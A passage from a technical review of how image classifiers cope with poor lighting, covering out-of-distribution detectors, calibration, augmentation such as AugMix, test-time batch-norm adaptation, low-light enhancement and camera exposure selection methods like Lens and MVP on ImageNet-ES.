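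Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 5, 2 and 1, and the extra class scores 3. MSP is 94% and ViM is 11%, so both suggest a familiar image. If an unfamiliar object produces the same three class scores but a longer residual that raises the extra score to 7, MSP stays at 94% but ViM rises to 87%, which suggests an unfamiliar image.

An almost black image can have the opposite effect. If its features shrink towards the shifted origin, the class scores and the residual all approach zero. With 1,000 classes, the MSP and ViM scores both approach 0.1%, which leads to rejection under MSP but acceptance under ViM. Real features don't vanish completely, because bias terms inside the network keep some of them active.

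Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on completely black, white and grey images, and found that ViM's results depended on the network. With two versions of ConvNeXt, ViM accepted every image. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, it accepted none of the black images, 46% of the grey ones and all of the white ones. MSP rejected every image with all three networks.

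### Accept, reject or judge by the answer

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept or flag a badly lit image of a known class. Under the full-spectrum benchmark, a common test used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector should accept such images. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network's output unreliable.

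Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the verdict should depend on the model. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $y$ is the correct one, the detector's target is

$$z(x)=\begin{cases}+1\ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ -1\ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x)\neq y.\end{cases}$$

The same rule covers ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels and all images of unknown classes, which it can't label correctly. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier labels correctly. Misclassified images tend to have lower scores, so leaving them out raises the threshold, and the detector catches more errors.

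If a system must either accept or reject all slightly dim images, accepting them is better. At a brightness factor of 0.7, ResNet50 still labelled 84% of the ImageNet-BV photographs correctly, so rejecting them all would discard more than five correct answers for every wrong one.

At a brightness factor of 0.05, which makes an image almost black, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Geng and colleagues tested classified about 22 in 100 images correctly. Accepting every image would let through about 78 errors, and rejecting every image would discard the 22 correct answers. The model-specific rule is meant to accept the 22 and reject the 78. Their version of the network without bias terms kept its normal accuracy at that brightness, so many images that should be rejected with the ordinary network should be accepted with that one.

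A system in use has no access to the correct label, so the definition can only serve as a standard for judging detectors. If a photograph of a tabby cat is completely black and the classifier happens to guess "tabby cat", the detector should accept the image under this definition, although no detector could determine that the guess is correct. An operator may also want a warning that a lamp has failed while the classifier is still accurate. For that purpose, the detector should flag every shifted image, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

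In Averly and Chao's tests, shifted images were harder to reject when the classifier was more accurate. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of the images correctly and a CLIP version 60.6%. MSP, with its usual threshold, accepted 71.6% of the images with the ResNet-50 and 92.3% with the CLIP version. Accepting more shifted images is a fault only if the goal is to reject them all. Their datasets contain changes of style and content, but none isolates lighting.

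### Five detectors on ImageNet-ES

Baek and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet-ES, their dataset of photographs of a screen, with an EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. Besides MSP and ViM, they tested ODIN, which rescales the class scores and slightly alters the input; ReAct, which caps unusually large features; and ASH, which removes most of the weaker features.

The detectors' scores clearly separated the original photographs from pictures of textures that belonged to no known class, but the scores of the ImageNet-ES photographs were spread across the whole range between these two groups. Accepting or rejecting all the ImageNet-ES photographs would therefore conflict with many of their individual scores.

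Baek and colleagues then applied the model-specific definition. The ViM scores of correctly and incorrectly classified photographs overlapped heavily, while MSP separated them more clearly. The team also averaged the scores over 1,000 photographs at each of 54 combinations of lamps and camera settings. A useful detector should accept more photographs where the classifier is more accurate. MSP and ODIN mostly did, but the relation was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM. At settings where accuracy approached zero, ViM scored the photographs as increasingly familiar and accepted many that the classifier had mislabelled.

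To compare the final decisions, they used the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and $R$ is the share of correctly labelled images that the detector accepts. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently did better than ViM and ASH. On five datasets of unknown classes, however, ViM did best. A developer who chose a detector by its results on unknown classes would thus have picked one of the two worst for these photographs.

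F1 allows a fair comparison of detectors at the same setting, but it also rises with the classifier's accuracy. A detector that accepts everything has $R=1$ and $P$ equal to the accuracy $a$, so its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$, which is 89% at 80% accuracy and 10% at 5% accuracy. Averly and Chao conclude from F1 scores that errors on shifted images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate, but part of that relationship follows from the formula. Their comparison of detectors is less affected. MSP was generally the best of five methods at separating right answers from wrong ones, which agrees with the ImageNet-ES result.

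A likely reason is that MSP and ViM measure different things. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that confidence measures uncertainty about which known label fits, while feature methods measure distance from the training features. Neither shows whether an image comes from a different distribution. In one example, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so a feature-based detector was barely better than chance at identifying the dogs as new.

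For a dim photograph of a known class, the user roughly needs to know how uncertain the label is. Darkness can weaken familiar features without adding unusual ones, so ViM may not flag the photograph. But low confidence doesn't reveal its cause, since a well-lit photograph of two similar dog breeds can produce it as easily as a failed lamp can.

### Picking the best of 27 photographs

In a 2025 experiment, Baek and colleagues tested whether a score could identify the best of several photographs of the same picture. For each ImageNet-ES picture, they selected the best-scoring photograph from 27 camera settings and checked the classifier's label. They compared the classifier's confidence with four OOD scores, including KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The table gives the resulting accuracy. Its last two columns show the accuracy with the best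 single setting for all pictures and with the best setting for each picture.

| Classifier | Confidence | ViM | ReAct | ASH | KNN | Best fixed setting | Best setting per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.8% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 47.2% | 53.2% | 54.1% | 87.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.8% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 55.9% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 92.3% |
| Swin | 89.7% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 61.2% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
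| DeiT | 85.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 95.0% |

Confidence was 8 to 20 points better than the best OOD score. ASH did worst with every classifier, and almost all the photographs it selected with DeiT were misclassified. ViM and KNN came within one point of the best fixed setting in every row. They probably selected nearly the same setting for most pictures, which would mean they could find a good general exposure but couldn't adapt it to each picture.

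### Confident errors

A score can rank photographs well and still give misleading probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts images into $B$ groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

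Here $n_b$ of the $n$ images fall in group $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are that group's accuracy and average confidence. If a classifier labels 140 of 200 dim photographs correctly and has 90% confidence in each label, the error is 20 percentage points.

Darkening an image can make a classifier's confidence too low. In a network without bias terms, suppose the correct class scores 12 points higher than each of the other 999, so the confidence is 99.4%. Halving every pixel value halves that lead to 6 points and lowers the confidence to 29%. Reducing the pixels to a quarter of their original values lowers it to 2%. The label is still correct, but a detector that rejects images below 38% confidence would reject both darker versions. The confidence of Geng and colleagues' bias-free ResNet-50 must also have fallen far below its accuracy.

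Ordinary networks carry the opposite risk, overconfidence, because their confidence on very dark images approaches their confidence on a black image. If that confidence were 60% and accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing, the classifier would be overconfident by nearly 60 percentage points. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, MSP rejected the black images, so confidence on them was below the threshold. But a very dark image still contains faint patterns that could raise the network's confidence.

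Researchers seldom publish calibration error for brightness alone, but the experiment with 27 camera settings did measure how often a classifier's most confident prediction was wrong. ResNet-18 misclassified the photograph it was most confident about for 26% of the pictures on the screen and 65% of the printed ones. For 14% of the screen pictures and 18% of the prints, that photograph was misclassified but one taken at another setting was labeled correctly. Baek and colleagues attribute these cases to overconfidence, although with 27 attempts per picture, some of the correct labels may be lucky. The figures are not calibration errors, because a mistake at 40% confidence counts the same as one at 99%.

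The usual threshold, set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, does not limit the share of errors among the images accepted after a shift. On ImageNet-R, which involves a different kind of shift, MSP with ResNet-50 accepted 71.6% of the images. ResNet-50 labelled only 36.2% of all the images correctly, so at least 49% of the accepted images had wrong labels.

Confident errors are especially harmful when a lighting fault lasts. A broken lamp affects every image until someone repairs it, so the same mistake can recur thousands of times without one rejected image to alert the operator.

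### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors have had mixed results under covariate shift, and few of the tests isolate lighting. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, a detection score computed from the class scores. In tests on covariate-shifted images, it reduced the false positive rate of an existing CLIP-based method by 2.20% with one training example per class and by 1.17% with four. *An Information-Theoretic Framework* reports larger gains on deliberately manipulated and computer-generated images, but these results provide little evidence about performance in dim lighting.

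ASH was one of the worst methods on ImageNet-ES but did best on the full-spectrum benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. These results are compatible because the benchmark counts accepting a shifted image of a known class as correct even if the classifier mislabels it, whereas the ImageNet-ES test counts accepting such a misclassified image as an error.

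In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study whether detectors can tell known objects from unknown ones when both are seen in the same bad conditions. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which include brightness and contrast, to images of both groups at the highest severity. Detectors that rely on training statistics, such as ViM and KNN, fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random known image gets a more familiar score than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

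Their method, DART, keeps a running average of the features of images that it takes to be known and another for those that it takes to be unknown. It scores each new image by its distances $d_K$ and $d_U$ from the two averages:

$$1-\frac{d_K}{d_K+d_U}$$

DART gives a score of 0.75 to an image at distance 2 from the average for known objects and 6 from the average for unknown ones. When the lighting changes, both averages move with the incoming images. On the corrupted ImageNet benchmark, DART raised AUROC by at least 9 points over earlier methods. The main tests used batches with equal numbers of known and unknown images, which is far from what most cameras record. If a batch held only known objects, half of them in shadow, DART might separate them by lighting instead, because it always divides a batch into two groups. It is also meant to find unknown objects in bad light, not to detect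 when the classifier mistakes a dimly lit cat for a dog.

### Watching the pixels instead

A much simpler monitor calculates the average pixel value and the share of pixels at 0 or 255. It needs no neural network, and a classifier's overconfidence can't affect it. It would flag the black images and white images that ViM accepted, as well as images from a camera pointed into the sun. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used a similar rule to filter the SNAP photographs.

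A system that checks only average brightness will miss any change that leaves the average the same, such as a loss of contrast or a dark room that auto exposure has compensated for. It can also miss a shadow on the object if a brighter background offsets it. Counting clipped pixels doesn't help with any of these, and it can raise false alarms, because a street lamp at night may saturate part of a usable picture.

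The monitor also doesn't measure how much a given change affects a particular model. In tests by Hu and colleagues, doubling the pixel values reduced AlexNet's accuracy far more than ResNet50's, so one limit wouldn't suit both. Brightness also depends on the subject. A photo of a white cat on snow is brighter than one of a black cat on a dark sofa under the same lighting, so a change in brightness doesn't always mean the lighting has changed.

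Averaging the brightness of many images from a fixed camera reduces the effect of subject matter. Suppose the average pixel value varies between images with a standard deviation of 30, and a failing lamp lowers it by 15. That drop is hard to detect in a single image, but the mean of 100 independent images has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{100}=3$, so the drop is five times the standard error. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the images would need to be spread over a longer period. Outdoors, a fixed brightness threshold would raise an alarm every evening. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days avoids these alarms, but it would never flag a street that is too dark for the classifier every night.

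## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy for lighting errors also tests what causes them. If a network errs because its weights or normalisation statistics suit only ordinary brightness, training it on images with edited brightness or recomputing those statistics should restore most of the lost accuracy. If the photograph never recorded the detail that identifies the object, neither remedy will help, and the only solution is to take a different photograph.

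### Brightness jitter and AugMix

Data augmentation alters training images at random and keeps their labels. The simplest version for light is brightness jitter, which multiplies each training image by a random brightness factor. With factors between 0.6 and 1.4, a network may receive the same photograph at 0.7 in one pass through the data and at 1.3 in the next, and training adjusts its weights and biases towards the same label both times. This can work very well when the test images are edited in the same way. For example, after training on darkened images, Geng and colleagues' ordinary networks roughly matched bias-free ones on such images.

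AugMix is a better test of whether training on some edits helps with others, because Hendrycks and colleagues left brightness and contrast edits out of it. For each training image $x$, the program makes three altered copies $c_i(x)$ by applying one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or solarizing it (inverting all pixel values above a threshold). It blends the copies with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, then blends the result with the original:

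$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

The program makes two such blends of each image. Training then penalises the network if its class probabilities for the original, $p_0$, differ from those for the blends, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

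Most of the benefit comes from the variety of operations. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, random chains of operations alone lowered a network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared AugMix with other methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 throughout. AutoAugment applies combinations of edits that an automatic search found useful. They removed the brightness and contrast edits here too. Stylized ImageNet adds copies of the training photographs repainted by software in the style of other pictures. The last three columns give corruption error, so lower is better.

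| Training | Error on undamaged images | Brightness | Contrast | Average of 15 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 79% | 80.6% |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 56% | 70% | 72.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 65% | 69% | 73.3% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 58% | 58% | 68.4% |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 59% | 52% | 64.9% |

AugMix has a much lower average error than AutoAugment but does slightly worse on brightness. Its large gain on contrast may come partly from training on low-contrast images, which its other operations can produce even though the contrast operation is left out. For example, solarizing with a threshold of 128 turns neighbouring pixels of 100 and 200 into 100 and 55. Blending the result equally with the original gives 100 and 127.5, which reduces the difference between the pixels from 100 to 27.5.

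### General robustness or similar damage

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined this kind of overlap systematically. They took the nine basic operations in AugMix and trained CIFAR-10 networks with every combination of them, 512 in all. To compare a training edit with a kind of test damage, they measured how each one changes a network's features on average. If $f(a)$ is the change caused by a training edit $a$ and $\bar f(c)$ the average change caused by the damage $c$, their minimal sample distance is

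$$d=\min_{a\in A}\lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a random sample of 100,000 training edits. If three edits lie at distances of 9, 6 and 2 from motion blur, the distance is 2, however rarely the closest edit occurs in training.

They chose the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Networks seem to need a larger share of examples to learn real darkness. In Loh and Chan's experiment, raising the share of dark training photographs from a tenth to a half added almost 10 points on dark test photographs, although a tenth was only 480 photographs.

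For 12 of the 15 kinds of damage, error was lower when the distance was smaller (rank correlation above 0.6). Mintun and colleagues give brightness as their example of a poor correlation, and suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that an average change in features represents it badly. Similarity to the test therefore explains the gains from augmentation better for noise and blur than for brightness.

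The ImageNet-C-bar benchmark uses ten kinds of image damage that are about as hard as those in ImageNet-C but change a network's features differently. An ordinary ResNet-50 had nearly the same error on both, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. Training with AugMix reduced the error to 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on ImageNet-C-bar, improvements of 8.9 and 5.3 points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of the training images, reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar.

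About three fifths of AugMix's gain carried over to unfamiliar kinds of image damage, but that fraction depends heavily on what the new benchmark contains. Leaving out two of its ten kinds of damage cuts AugMix's advantage to 3.1 points. Most of the ten are noise patterns and distortions, and none simply dims the picture, so the benchmark can't show how much of the gain extends to changes in lighting.

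### Training on photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues compared digital edits with real camera effects in their first ImageNet-ES study. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes. In three of the six runs, they replaced half of the training images with photographs of images on a screen, taken under varied camera settings and lighting, and left out those too distorted to identify. The test photographs showed 1,000 other pictures.

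The basic edits were colour jitter (random changes in brightness, contrast and colour), solarizing, and posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels). The advanced edits were AugMix and DeepAugment (which distorts an image by altering its representation inside another network). All six runs also used cropping, resizing and flipping. The last three columns give accuracy.

| Digital edits | Photographs of the screen in training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
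|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic | No | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and advanced | No | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| None | Yes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Basic | Yes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Basic and advanced | Yes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the basic edits raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. That drop could come from chance differences between training runs, but a gain on ImageNet-ES as large as the one on ImageNet-C would have been obvious. Colour jitter and the other basic edits added less than a point. Scaling an image's brightness doesn't reproduce the noise from a high ISO setting, so training on such images doesn't train a network to handle that noise in badly exposed photographs.

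Training on photographs of the screen raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, and adding digital edits to that training reduced the gain. Some of the 6.2 points may come from the networks learning features of the set-up, since the training and test photographs were taken with the same television and camera in the same dark room. Testing the same six networks on the printed pictures would show how much of the gain depends on the screen.

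The same study also tested a different ResNet-50, already trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. It scored 53.3% on the screen under auto exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, and 36.2% on the prints, compared with 17.6%. Baek and colleagues list this network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that AugMix is useless for real photographs. Fine-tuning on five pictures per class may be too short a trial to show any benefit.

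### Recomputing batch statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network on the unlabelled images that it is classifying. The simplest method replaces the fixed mean and variance in each batch normalisation layer with values from the current images, which cancels a brightness factor that the whole batch shares. Schneider and colleagues combine the two sets of statistics:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

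Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch, and $N$ is the weight of the training statistics, measured in images. The variances combine in the same way. Suppose a channel's mean is 10 in training and 5 on dark images, and $N$ is 16. A batch of one dark image lowers the combined mean to 9.7, and a batch of eight lowers it to 8.3.

On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when the statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same damage. Without the training statistics, the method needed about eight images to match the unmodified model, and 16 to 32 gave nearly the full benefit. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, got a similar result, 48.7% with 32 images. They also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 58.1%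 to 63.3%, so recomputing the statistics corrects something that augmentation does not.

These averages cover all 15 kinds of damage, and brightness can account for little of the improvement. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses only about 8 points of accuracy on the brightness images, so even perfectly correcting for brightness would raise the average by about half a point.

The benefit also disappears with very large training sets. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, the correction lowered the corruption error of a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from 66.6% to 56.7% when the network was trained on ImageNet alone. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same design had an error of 51.7% without the correction and 51.6% with it. In a larger version, the correction raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%.

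On real photographs taken with auto exposure, the method often lowered accuracy. Baek and colleagues tested three variants on ImageNet-ES and on the printed pictures. The first uses only the batch's statistics, and the second combines them with the training statistics. The third, Tent, also adjusts learned parameters in the network to make its predictions more certain.

| Network and photographs | No adaptation | Batch statistics only | Combined statistics | Tent |
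|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, screen | 39.2% | 30.7% | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-18, prints | 13.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, screen | 42.6% | 31.9% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, prints | 19.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 15.6% |

Only ResNet-18 on the prints improved. (Another table in the study gives EfficientNet-B0 51.2% on the screen without adaptation, apparently because it swaps two columns. With that figure, Tent would also have done harm.)

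The results probably differ from those on ImageNet-C partly because the batches are made up differently. In ImageNet-C, every image in a batch has the same kind and severity of damage. Auto exposure adjusts the camera for each picture, so a batch can mix light and dark images that need opposite corrections. But mixing can't explain the whole loss. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics still helped very slightly, whereas ResNet-18 lost 5 to 8.5 points on the screen.

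Batches that were too small or contained too few classes would explain a loss of accuracy. Suppose a channel responds to stripes, and its response averages 10 in training and about 14 on zebras. In a batch of only zebras, the mean is about 14, and normalisation subtracts that mean, so every response becomes roughly zero and the evidence for "zebra" is lost. Baek and colleagues don't report the batch size or the order of the photographs, so this explanation is a guess. It does fit the fact that, in all four rows of the table, keeping part of the training statistics gave better results than using the batch statistics alone.

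Sorting the photographs by exposure and then mixing the classes within each batch would test this explanation. If accuracy then rose instead of falling, the makeup of the batches caused the earlier drop. If not, the exposures must have changed the network's signals in ways that a new mean and variance can't correct.

Benz and colleagues assume that conditions stay the same for a short period, as the weather usually does for a car. That assumption would be false for a car driving in and out of the shade of trees. A fixed camera over a conveyor belt has steady light, but it may record only one kind of product for hours, which would cause the same problem as images of only zebras.

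### Colour-invariant layers

Instead of adapting to each batch, a developer can build the correction into the network's input. A colour-invariant layer replaces the pixel values with quantities that stay the same when the light changes. One such quantity is the difference between neighbouring pixels relative to their brightness. If $E$ is the value of one colour channel and $\nabla E$ its rate of change across the image, then

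$$W=\frac{|\nabla E|}{E},\qquad \frac{|\nabla (aE)|}{aE}=\frac{|\nabla E|}{E}.$$

Two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.5 differ by 25% of the darker value. Multiplying the image's brightness by a quarter changes them to 0.1 and 0.125, which still differ by 25%. Calculating $W$ separately for red, green and blue also cancels a uniform tint, because the tint multiplies each channel by its own constant factor.

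The layer divides at each point of the image, so it also works inside a shadow, where normalising the whole image fails. It still produces an edge at the shadow's border, because the light changes there.

The layer is less reliable for very dark pixels. Dividing by a value near zero is unstable, so a practical version adds a small constant to $E$, and this constant works like a bias term. With a constant of 0.01, the two pixels differ by 24% in normal light, 23% at a quarter of the brightness and 7% at a hundredth. Noise is also larger relative to the signal in dim light, and random differences between pixels show up as edges in $W$. The layer also discards absolute brightness, which helps to tell a white ball from a black one.

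A colour-invariant layer is thus suited to reducing the night-time loss of accuracy caused by the light's strength, colour and gradual variation across the scene. Much of the loss probably has other causes, since even the best enhancement and adaptation methods left accuracy on CODaN's night photographs far below the daytime score.

### Brightening the picture first

Low-light enhancement brightens a dark image, and often removes noise or raises local contrast, before the image goes to an unchanged classifier. On CODaN, Otsuka and colleagues' tone curve raised accuracy on night images by 10 points for a network trained on daytime photographs. But in *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*, networks trained on dark images did about as well without enhancement. Brightening therefore seems to help mainly by making night images look more like the daytime images the network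 was trained on.

Enhancing a picture can make it much clearer to a person without giving a classifier any new information. Suppose two surfaces in a dark photograph have pixel values of 10 and 14, with noise of 2 levels, and both look black on an ordinary display. Multiplying by 10 gives 100 and 140, which a person can easily distinguish, but it also raises the noise to 20 levels, so the difference is still twice the noise. A network already receives 10 and 14 as different numbers, and larger weights in its first layer would have the same effect as brightening.

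More elaborate enhancement methods guess at missing detail based on what photographs usually look like. The guesses can look good to a viewer but be wrong, and removing noise can also remove the texture of fur or fabric. These flaws may be one reason brightening lowered accuracy at the milder levels of darkness in *DarkQA*.

Im and colleagues found that random digital edits at test time didn't help either. They tested seven adaptation methods for CLIP on photographs taken with auto exposure. Adding random changes in hue, saturation and brightness to each method lowered its accuracy by 0.3 to 8.1 points on the screen and changed it by less than one point on the prints. Brightness edits can't restore highlights that the sensor clipped or shadows that it recorded as noise, and some edits move a usable picture further from the training data.

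### Choosing the exposure by confidence

The remaining option is to take a better photograph. Lens, the camera control method that Baek and colleagues introduced in their second study, takes several photographs of a scene at different settings, runs the classifier on each and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. It is the selection rule that did better than the out-of-distribution scores on ImageNet-ES. If $x_p$ is the photograph taken at setting $p$, Lens chooses

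$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \max_k\ P(k\mid x_p),$$

where $P(k\mid x_p)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The classifier needs no further training, and no one has to label the photographs.

The table gives accuracy when Lens chooses among all 27 manual settings. The third column, from the first ImageNet-ES study, gives accuracy at the single setting that worked best for each model on the screen.

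| Model | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Screen, best single setting | Prints, auto exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% | 78.6% | 80.1% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 62.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 60.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 79.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 84.3% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

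Lens raised accuracy by 9 to 47 points over auto exposure in these examples. EfficientNet-B3 with Lens beat OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 50 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues conclude that controlling the camera can make up for using a much smaller model. But Lens also improves OpenCLIP-h, which leads by 9.5 points on the screen when both models use Lens.

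Much of the gain comes from avoiding a bad exposure rather than from adapting to each scene. On the screen, the best single fixed setting beat Lens by 0.9 to 4.2 points for all eleven models that appear in both studies. Baek and colleagues compare Lens with a weaker fixed setting, which they chose to suit all the models on both the screen and the prints. On the prints, Lens averaged 59.8% over twelve models and this setting averaged 58.3%. Finding a good fixed setting requires labelled photographs, which the owner of a stationary camera could take. Lens should have a larger advantage where the light changes often.

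Choosing the photograph that the classifier is most confident about may also have a larger advantage over auto exposure when auto exposure works poorly. In the four print set-ups that Yuan and colleagues photographed, auto exposure did slightly better.

### Capture time

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds. Baek and colleagues reduced this time by taking only some of them. The table shows the results for ResNet-18.

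| Photographs taken | Time | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.41 s | 73.8% | 34.6% |
| Six at random | 0.53 s | 73.4% | 26.9% |
| The 18 quickest | 0.16 s | 73.7% | 25.1% |

Taking fewer photographs barely reduced accuracy on the screen, but on the prints it removed at least a third of the gain over auto exposure, which scored 13.1%. Taking the photographs with the fastest shutter speeds first works badly in dim scenes because those speeds admit the least light. With the nine fastest photographs, all at 1/1000 of a second, ResNet-18 classified 2.9% of the prints correctly.

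The published times appear to count only how long the shutter is open. Nine photographs at 1/1000 of a second, nine at 1/60 and nine at a quarter of a second add up to

$$9\times 0.001+9\times 0.0167+9\times 0.25\approx 2.41\ \text{seconds},$$

and the first two terms alone give 0.16. A real camera also needs time to change its settings and store each picture. When Baek and colleagues collected the photographs for ImageNet-ES, they paused for a second between settings. The pictures also stayed still, whereas a person walking past would appear in a different place in each photograph and as a blur in the slow ones.

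### When the most confident photograph is wrong

Lens only compares confidence scores between photographs of the same scene, so overconfidence does no harm if it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Lens fails when a bad photograph scores higher than a good one. For example, if a classifier labels a well-exposed photograph of a cat "cat" with 70% confidence and an almost black photograph of the same cat "crow" with 85%, Lens returns "crow". Networks with bias terms are at particular risk because they can be confident about nearly black images.

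Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy with a perfect choice among the 27 photographs would be 95.4% on the screen and 77.3% on the prints, compared with 85.6% and 59.8% for Lens. Lucky guesses inflate the figures for a perfect choice. Replacing confidence with entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes, made almost no difference.

Better training and better exposure can work together. With Lens, the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 65.1% on the prints, almost 22 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50. AugMix may help Lens directly by improving calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix reduced a measure of calibration error on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 23.0% to 8.5%, averaged over four networks.

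### Several exposures and a vote

In December 2025, Im and colleagues extended camera control to vision-language models with a method called MVP (Multi-View Physical-prompt), which they tested on CLIP. It replaces confidence with a measure of how familiar each photograph looks to the early layers of the network. For photograph $i$, the score is

$$S_i=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\rVert^2\Big),$$

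where $\mu_{i,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{i,l}$ are the mean and variance of the signals in layer $l$, and $\mu_{s,l}$ and $\sigma^2_{s,l}$ are the usual values for ImageNet photographs. A score near zero means that the photograph produces ordinary signals.

MVP makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of each of the 27 photographs and calculates each photograph's score from the copies with more confident predictions. It keeps the five photographs with the highest scores, along with their copies, for a total of 320 images. It then selects the 3% with the most certain predictions, about nine images, and each counts as one vote for a class. Voting limits the effect of overconfidence, because a label with 99% confidence counts no more than one with 80%.

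MVP reached 87.9% accuracy on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. CLIP scored 82.5% and 61.1% with Lens, and 49.0% and 37.7% with auto exposure. Part of MVP's lead over Lens comes from using a version of CLIP with learned prompts, which are extra inputs tuned on labelled images. That version scored 84.4% and 64.7% with Lens, so MVP's new selection and voting steps added about 3 points.

Most of those 3 points don't require several exposures. Voting over cropped copies of only the photograph with the highest familiarity score gave 86.9% accuracy on the screen and 66.7% on the prints. Voting over all 27 photographs gave 87.3% and 66.4%.

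The choice of layers matters far more. Im and colleagues used the first three of CLIP's twelve layers. Using the last three instead lowered accuracy on the prints from 67.3% to 18.9%. Early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and contrast, which exposure changes directly, while late layers mostly represent what the picture shows. This may also explain why ViM, which uses the features entering a network's last layer, was poor at judging exposures.

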